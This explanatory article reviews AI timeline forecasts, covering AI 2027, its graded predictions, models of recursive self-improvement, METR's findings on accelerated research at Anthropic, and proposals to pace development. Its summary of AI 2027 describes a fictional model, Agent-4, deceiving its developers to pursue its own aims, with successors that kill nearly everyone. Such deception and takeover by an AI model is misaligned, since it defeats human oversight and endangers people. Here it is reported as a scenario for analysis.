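| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts do, and training on games leads to useful agents | Meta's Cicero played well in 2022; agents came from training on code, mathematics and web research | Wrong on date and method |
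| 2025 | Developers improve models by running them longer before they answer | Reasoning models have done this since late 2024 | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, and AI assistants do serious economic work | Use is higher than that, and agents do much programming work | Right |
| 2026 | Chatbots speak of pains, pleasures and political wishes, because users find that interesting | Companies train their models to give different answers | Unclear |

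These verdicts draw on two existing gradings. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. His yearly counts add up to 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong. The fully correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024, and technical claims did better than claims about society. He spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mainly on intuition, and changed several scores after consulting Lifland. In the other grading, Collier's 2026 interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo assesses his own essay. The two gradings sometimes disagree. For example, Spicer counted the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive predictions, but Collier pointed out that companies did train some.

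Neither grading is an independent test, and both depend on which sentences the graders counted as predictions. But vague wording can't explain the best results. In 2021 few people expected companies to shift from making models bigger to having them use more computation on each answer, or said when it would happen. Kokotajlo told Collier that for each technology he had asked what the obvious next step would be, and that he got the exact years right partly by luck.

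Some of Kokotajlo's predictions were wrong. He thought AI companions would play video games with their users, but later realised that processing the images is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue. He expected technology companies to keep steering political debate through moderation, and to use AI to do it, but many of them drew back. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, adds that the United States limited chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than in the story. Kokotajlo also expected excitement to fade in 2024, which did not happen. He was right that AI would not have sped up world economic growth by 2026.

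One of his inputs was much less accurate than his dates. He based his costs on Cotra's forecast but assumed somewhat faster progress, so training that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million in 2025. That is a hundredfold fall, or about 2.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues report a combined rate of 4.5-fold a year for hardware and algorithms, which would have cut the cost about 1,800-fold over the same period. Some of the essay's accuracy therefore came from luck or from errors that cancelled out.

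The essay stops at 2026 because Kokotajlo never finished the next chapter. He later wrote that his median date for AGI had been about 2029 and that, in his draft for 2027, AI took over from people. Many readers who expected AGI decades later had found the published part plausible, and he thought they had missed where it was heading. The essay's track record doesn't test that ending, because it covers the shift from text predictors to chatbots, long reasoning and agents. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* forecasts a shorter period but has to get more technological changes right.

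### The story of AI 2027

The later scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its plot is a chain in which each step makes the next one possible:

1. In mid-2025 AI agents can order a meal or add up a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and few people use them. Specialised agents for programming and research already save some users hours of work.
2. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because this would help it outpace China and its American rivals. Its model Agent-1 automates much of the routine coding in 2026. By the end of that year, AI makes the company's software research 1.9 times as fast.
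3. In early 2027 OpenBrain's models learn continually from new data. By March it has a superhuman coder and runs about 200,000 copies. Research speeds up only about fourfold, because experiments need computing power and the copies are weaker at judging which experiments to run.
4. By September a successor, Agent-4, is better than any person at AI research as a whole. Algorithms now improve about 50 times as fast as people alone could manage.
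5. By the end of 2027 this research has produced superintelligence.

In the autumn of 2027, before the last of these steps, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them to pursue its own aims. In one ending, the company keeps using it because it fears losing the race, and Agent-4's successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from the same beginning. They describe much of the scenario as guesswork.

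The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth steps. If computing power for experiments limits the pace of research, a company could automate all its coding and still wait months for results. The scenario allows for this with the fourfold limit, but it predicts that better choice of experiments will overcome much of the shortage. A reader who doubts that can accept the first two steps and still reject 2027 as the date for superintelligence.

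### How the scenario compared with 2025 and 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo have checked the scenario against events, and their group, the AI Futures Project, published the first results in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of its pace in the scenario. At 50%, a change that takes six months in the scenario takes a year in reality. They put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

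| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The closer race also changes the events of the scenario, because a company with almost no lead has less time to stop and investigate a suspicious model.

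The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which grew roughly on schedule, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July 2026 they revised their estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, after dropping some older predictions.

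They turn the pace into a date by stretching the scenario from its publication, at about 2025.25 in decimal years:

date = 2025.25 + (date in scenario − 2025.25) / pace

Their calculation places the full automation of coding at the start of 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, it moves to about December 2027, and at 75%, to about July 2027. These dates assume that progress stays at a constant fraction of the story's speed, although the story speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research. Results from 2025 and 2026 test only the slower period before that. The February grading also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which put the transition from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

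The scenario's predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate than those for early 2026. In the story, Chinese leaders merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring chips, which the authors think has probably not happened. They consider their largest error to be predicting a rise in public interest, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed none. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security can stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, but the authors doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic are secure even against AI agents.

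In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion a year. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If both reports are correct, revenue is again higher than in the scenario and valuation is lower.

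### From task length to a date

AI 2027 describes one plausible path, and its authors published separate timeline models that give a probability for each year. When the scenario came out, they already expected later dates than the one in its title. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 at the time, while his model gave December 2028. Someone could reject the models and still find the scenario plausible, or do the reverse.

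The models' main method started from METR's time horizon, in the stricter version that requires 80% success instead of the usual 50%. The forecaster estimates the horizon H₁ that an AI would need to take over a company's coding, and counts how many doublings separate it from the present horizon H₀. If each doubling takes d months, the time left is

T = d × log₂(H₁ / H₀)

For example, suppose the present horizon is two hours and the job requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, which take 40 months at four months each. But the trend might speed up. A person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier. If the first doubling takes d months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take 10d × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

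| Horizon needed | Doublings from two hours | Steady, 7 months each | Steady, 4 months each | 4 months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 6.4 | 45 months | 26 months | 20 months |
| One working year | 10.0 | 70 months | 40 months | 26 months |
| Ten working years | 13.3 | 93 months | 53 months | 30 months |

The answers run from under two years to nearly eight, and present data cannot rule out any of them. On the accelerating curve, the total time can never exceed 10d, or 40 months, so AI reaches a horizon of any length within that time. The assumed shape of the curve therefore affects the answer far more than the horizon METR has measured.

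An incorrect curve in a graph the authors had shared illustrates this sensitivity. METR's 80% horizon advanced at 66% of the scenario's pace when measured against that curve, but at 104% when measured against a central curve that the model actually produced. The scenario therefore looks far too fast in the first comparison and slightly too slow in the second.

A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also objected that software engineering involves much more than a series of individual tasks, and asked what test score would show that AI could take it over. Another compared the forecasting models with Cotra's, in which one wrong estimate of algorithmic progress mattered more than the many other parameters.

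The authors have accepted much of this. In their August 2026 update, they call the uncertainty about the curve a huge weakness of the time-horizon method and write that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite horizon does. They kept the method but added two others. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

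Since an uplift of 1 means no help at all, they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when coding is fully automated:

T = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Starting from August 2026, that leads to about May 2028. This method is also sensitive to its inputs. Estimates of present uplift range from 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 with the same doubling time moves the date to about May 2029. Starting from 4 and using the doubling time of three and a half months derived from Anthropic's surveys moves it to about May 2027. The last two dates are two years apart, a much narrower range than the time-horizon table gives.

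A reader of the update raised a more basic objection, that a tool that multiplies a programmer's output by any factor still produces nothing without a programmer. The full model partly addresses this by representing coding as many tasks of varying difficulty. Full automation arrives when AI can do all of them, and the model calculates the corresponding uplift. But the spread of difficulty comes from the estimated growth of uplift, not from any observation of how hard the last tasks will be.

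### Forecasts for the automated coder

The authors now forecast when the automated coder will arrive. They define it as existing when the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described the change as a delay from 2027. Kokotajlo wrote on X that their timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still".

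In April, Kokotajlo reversed direction and moved his median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. By then they estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, and faster doubling means it reaches any given length sooner.

Their dates became slightly earlier again in August. Because the horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave nearly the same date, Kokotajlo adopted the combined result and moved it forward by one month to allow for the pace of *AI 2027*. Lifland moved the model's date later, because unknown errors had made his previous model too fast and a shortage of training data might slow progress. Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

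The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously influenced their choices. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own values for the full model. Outsiders could test the agreement by choosing inputs without seeing the dates they produce.

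As of 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had published no newer timeline forecast. Its only later post was Kokotajlo's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

### What a detailed scenario is good for

Every added detail makes a story less likely to be entirely true, yet people often find a detailed story more likely than its outline, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. If a scenario contains 20 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9^20, or about 12%. It is fairer to expect 18 of the 20 to be right.

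Detail also makes a forecast easier to check. A forecast that AI would score 85% on a named test by mid-2025 failed within months, whereas "AI will transform the economy" has no deadline. A scenario's claims are linked, so if AI improves more slowly than expected, most of the dates slip together. Measuring the pace of progress is therefore more useful than counting correct predictions, but it can also protect a scenario from refutation, since its authors can always push the dates back. Events in the wrong order would be better evidence against the scenario, such as an AI company automating nearly all its coding with little change in the speed of its research.

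Kokotajlo values scenarios partly for the questions they raise. Writing about 2026 forced him to ask how chatbots would describe their own feelings to millions of people, a subject he had not thought to forecast. He also thinks concrete stories help people who talk past each other when they use phrases such as "fast takeoff". Lawfare describes a related use, "scenario scrutiny", in which someone proposing a policy writes out in detail how it would work in practice.

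Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts in a similar way. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. By that standard, *AI 2027* can be useful even if it is wrong about the year. It is less useful to an official who must divide spending between this danger and others, since that decision requires a probability.

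A widely read forecast may also change what it predicts, a problem that Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. According to 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and video versions have had millions of views. Officials who take the warning seriously might slow AI development and so prevent the events in the scenario. Others might conclude that a race with China has already begun and join it, which would make the scenario more accurate. Nobody has measured either effect, and a large readership alone is not evidence that any government or company changed its plans.

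Kokotajlo now writes openly to influence events. In July 2026 he and five colleagues published "AI 2040: Plan A", which he described to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) as a proposal, not a prediction. Its main idea, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until around 2040.

Accordingly, since August 2026 the group's timeline forecasts have applied only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the technical question from the political one but makes the forecasts harder to test. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, the absence of an automated coder in 2030 will not show that the forecasts were wrong.

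## AI systems that do AI research

Many forecasters think the most important threshold is when AI can do AI research. After that, each generation of models would help build the next one sooner, and progress could accelerate even if a company hired nobody and bought no more chips. The pre-AGI period would then end inside a few laboratories, months or years before anything unusual appeared in the economy. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on this mechanism. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at one leading company, but not that the process could sustain itself.

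### From Good's argument to Davidson's model

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

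Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, roughly how much intelligence a machine gains by using what it has to improve itself. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machine's ability to find them, the process fades out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the automation of research from what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without more staff or chips. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down, or see progress accelerate while people still did part of the work.

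The usual name for the process, "recursive self-improvement", blurs this distinction. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, and others only for growth that needs no human help (METR, 2026). Two people can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built an early formal model of the process in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. At the 20% point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to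 world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. The measure concerns what AI could do, so slow adoption does not lengthen the takeoff.

Davidson then divided a distance by a speed. His best guess for the distance was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI at the 20% point, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is the combined growth from better software, cheaper chips and higher spending. At half an order of magnitude a year, four orders of magnitude take eight years. He refined this figure in stages:

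| What the calculation includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Growing human investment, in a simple sum | 8 |
| The same, with more bottlenecks and complications | 12 |
| AI's own contribution to research and to the economy | 5 |
| Uncertainty about the inputs (median result) | 3 |

AI's own contribution cuts the best-guess time by more than half. Davidson's personal estimate kept the median of three years, with a 10% chance of about four months or less and a 10% chance of 20 years or more. He expected superintelligence within another year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

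Davidson also assumed that AI research would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In some of his simulations, AI has already taken over most research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks elsewhere, which is the pattern the laboratory hypothesis predicts. The model has important limits because it assumes that enough compute would have produced AGI even with the methods of 2020, and because it leaves out data and the delay between developing a system and deploying it.

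### When progress speeds itself up

One number, r, captures the strength of the loop. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research per month. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it, but the work goes twice as fast. The time for each doubling, as a multiple of the previous one, is

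2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the previous one if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months | 2.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 8 months | 4.0 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 5 years |
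| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24 months | 7.3 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 years | 31 years |

When r is 2, the formula fits any number of doublings into about 41 months. Genewein and colleagues call this growth hyperbolic because the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. They add that in natural finite systems, frictions typically slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point AI research would slow in this way.

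Cunningham and colleagues estimate the counterpart of r by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the research effort behind it, counting both staff and computing power. That gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the boundary between an explosion and a slowdown. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they list vary widely. If research effort triples each year, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of 2.1, while a 1.5-fold gain, one estimate for the basic training of small models, gives 0.37. Present data are therefore consistent with either outcome.

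### The need for experiments

The calculation above assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research. That may not hold, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Suppose a company can run 100 tests a week. If AI gives it ten times as many ideas, it can choose the most promising ones, but it can still test only 100 a week. Experiments already use most of the computing power that goes to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

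If doubling the software multiplies research effort by 2^s, the ratio becomes 2^(1/r − s), and progress accelerates only when r × s is greater than 1. With r at 2 and s at 0.5, each doubling of software raises research effort by 41%, and every doubling takes as long as the one before. With the same r and any smaller s, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The main counterargument is that better algorithms make experiments cheaper too, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if results from small models hold for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic gains have been larger at the scale of the leading models, and they illustrate the extreme case with

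C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further improvements to the algorithms do not raise C until the company trains with more compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labour can replace experimental compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

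Even without a shortage of chips, progress driven by AI could surge and then stall. AI helps most with work whose results a program can check, such as making code run faster on a chip. If that code already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. The acceleration might also stay confined to work that is easy to score, in which case the economy would change much less than the laboratories.

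### Trials, surveys and autonomous tests

In METR's 2025 trial, Joel Becker and colleagues randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are now obsolete, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed matters more today, because most later evidence on how much AI helps researchers is self-reported.

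Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported roughly fourfold gains with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They want a new randomised trial to measure how much research productivity rises when people get a better model.

Tests in which AI works alone show more modest results. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors have made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the code and up to $10,000 each, but they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking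 Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help pick apples and quickly clear the low branches. A company that uses agents on its code for the first time may therefore see a large gain that it cannot repeat.

AI systems have shown further weaknesses in more open-ended research. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examine four attempts at autonomous research and report problems both in judging which ideas to pursue and in carrying them out. In *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues had found that AI's research ideas earned high ratings compared with people's, but a proposal that reads well may still fail when tested.

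### The companies' own figures

The companies' figures suggest a much larger role for AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* relays Anthropic's claims that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before its coding agent appeared, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since agents may write more of them than a task needs. Anthropic also compared the next steps that people and models chose in real research. Mythos Preview's choice was better than the person's 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

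In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of who directs its AI research. Claude was rated as having "led" under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so errors in their judgement could affect the result. A rising share also does not necessarily mean faster research, because people may hand over easy projects first. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

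OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI's staff evidently think the agents are worth using, but spending is only indirect evidence of what the company gets from them.

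### How strong the loop was in September

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether AI progress had become self-sustaining. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, and the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining quantity, the increase in research effort from each extra point on the index, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the upgrade alone would have had to make Anthropic's researchers 15% more productive.

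Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If the staff's fourfold estimate is right, productivity rose about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The fourfold estimate is probably too high, but even the 9% gain it implies is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

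The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. The tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But research effort has also grown faster recently, which lowers the estimated return. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is most useful for identifying which figures the companies should publish.

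### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, according to Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that he did not consider the process fully autonomous.

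Later that month, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the same danger. They included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The group wrote that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The technology writer Ramez Naam replied in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" that the data did not show one. OpenAI's results on real research tasks looked flat to him. The best score among released models on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen at a steady rate since late 2024, which also suggested that there was no explosion. If AI had made research much faster, he could fairly ask why the products were not improving faster too.

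For an outside investigation, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 staff. In its report of 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of the Epoch index. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's broader judgement that the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

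Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. People still ran the research and used the models mostly as assistants.

The finding explains how Naam and Amodei could read the evidence so differently. METR's estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Without the newest of them, the estimate was about 1.7. TheZvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. This supports the idea that acceleration appears inside laboratories first, although the evidence comes from one company.

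The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would without AI. METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence. If the answers were accurate, most of the gain was lost between the individual researcher's work and the finished model, since the company as a whole sped up only about twofold.

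METR acknowledged other weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, but he accepts that it makes METR's work harder to check.

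While AI is taking over a growing share of the research, progress speeds up even if r is well below 1, so a twofold acceleration doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. The value of r becomes decisive only when little human work is left to replace. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

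Forecasters nevertheless moved their predicted dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi reports that the AI Futures Project now considers fully automated AI research in 2027 more likely than not, though he puts the chance somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Sarma and colleagues at RAND had been more cautious, advising planners to revise long timelines once AI substantially automates over 50% of AI research. Anthropic's 26% is about half that threshold, if "leading" work is comparable to automating it.

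### Proposals to slow the loop

More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter in the summer asking the government to support ways of pacing automated AI development. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an analysis of the letter by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published on Noahpinion, identifies three separate claims. The first is that companies are close to automating their research, the second is that this would be dangerous, and the third is that being able to slow it down is a good remedy. Someone can accept the first two and doubt the third, since slower AI would also mean slower progress in medicine. The analysis favours preparing cheap measures now that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

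In his September essay, Amodei asked for three further steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*: outside evaluators in every leading company with the same access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. He argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to admit evaluators too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed a slowdown.

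In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model work on future models, except for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has also delayed the basic training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

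Suppose r is 2, the first doubling of software takes a year, and each new model brings one doubling. A 60-day wait of this kind would make little difference at first. By the sixth doubling, the formula for r gives a research time of only about two months, so the wait would double the length of the cycle. No generation could take less than 60 days, however capable the models became, so the loop could not run away in the way Good described.

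The limit would bind only the companies subject to it. Amodei himself wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that nobody would control the regulators the plan relies on, and that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors.

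The rule would be hard to enforce even within one country, because it covers how a company uses a model before anyone outside has seen it. Inspectors would need at least the access METR had at Anthropic, and the freedom to publish what they found.

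## AI as a normal technology

AI as a normal technology is the view that AI will transform society over several decades, as electricity and computers did, and that no laboratory achievement will divide history into periods before and after AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, proposed it in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which they are expanding into a book. They compare AI's eventual effect to that of the Industrial Revolution and do not predict that its abilities will stop growing, though the word "normal" misleads some readers about this. They reject the idea of a pre-AGI period because they think the slowest steps between an invention and its effects come after the laboratory work is done.

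### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. Narayanan (2026) illustrated them with software engineering in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul.

| Stage | In software engineering | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models learn to write code | Computing costs, data that only real-world use can supply, researchers' habit of following popular ideas |
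| Products | Companies build coding agents around the models | The work of making a model dependable enough for a particular job |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to direct and check the agents | The time people need to learn new tools and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Firms might write their own tailored software instead of buying it | Changes to organisations, laws and norms, which many people have to agree on |

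Early adoption and adaptation together make up diffusion. RAND's three stages also separate capability from social change, but Narayanan and Kapoor add the claim that adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

Developers also need feedback from later stages to make progress in earlier ones, as the essay *Lab vs. Life* explains. Engineers learn how a driverless car handles rare situations only by putting it on the road, and Waymo's cars have been in development for some 20 years. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a company develops superintelligence almost entirely in its own laboratory.

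Unreliability causes much of the delay between a capable model and a useful product. Suppose two agents both score 70% on a test. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can assign it those and leave the rest to people. The other has a 30% chance of failing each time it attempts any task, so it has less than a one in a thousand chance of doing a daily job for 20 days without failing (0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008). Narayanan reports that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. The team measured how consistent agents are, how well they handle small changes, whether they notice their own mistakes, and how much damage their failures do. Over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

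### What factories did with electricity

Narayanan uses the history of factories to explain why adaptation is slow. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power, left the rest of the factory unchanged, and were disappointed. The large gains came after they realised that wires could carry power anywhere, so they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, as on an assembly line. The change also required new training, hiring practices and labour laws, and took about 40 years. Narayanan expects firms to be disappointed in the same way if they treat AI agents as the drop-in replacements for workers that Aschenbrenner predicted.

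Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830, some six decades after James Watt patented his engine. One reason is that even large gains in a small part of the economy add little to the total. If steam-powered industries make up 2% of the economy and double their productivity, productivity in the whole economy rises by only about 2%.

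The payoff from computing was also delayed, and the economist Paul Krugman notes that the example of electrification helped economists predict the delay. He therefore calls electrification a good precedent, but he wants to give equal weight to two other episodes. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s ended disappointingly early. A forecaster who based predictions about AI on either boom would expect something quite different from a 40-year wait.

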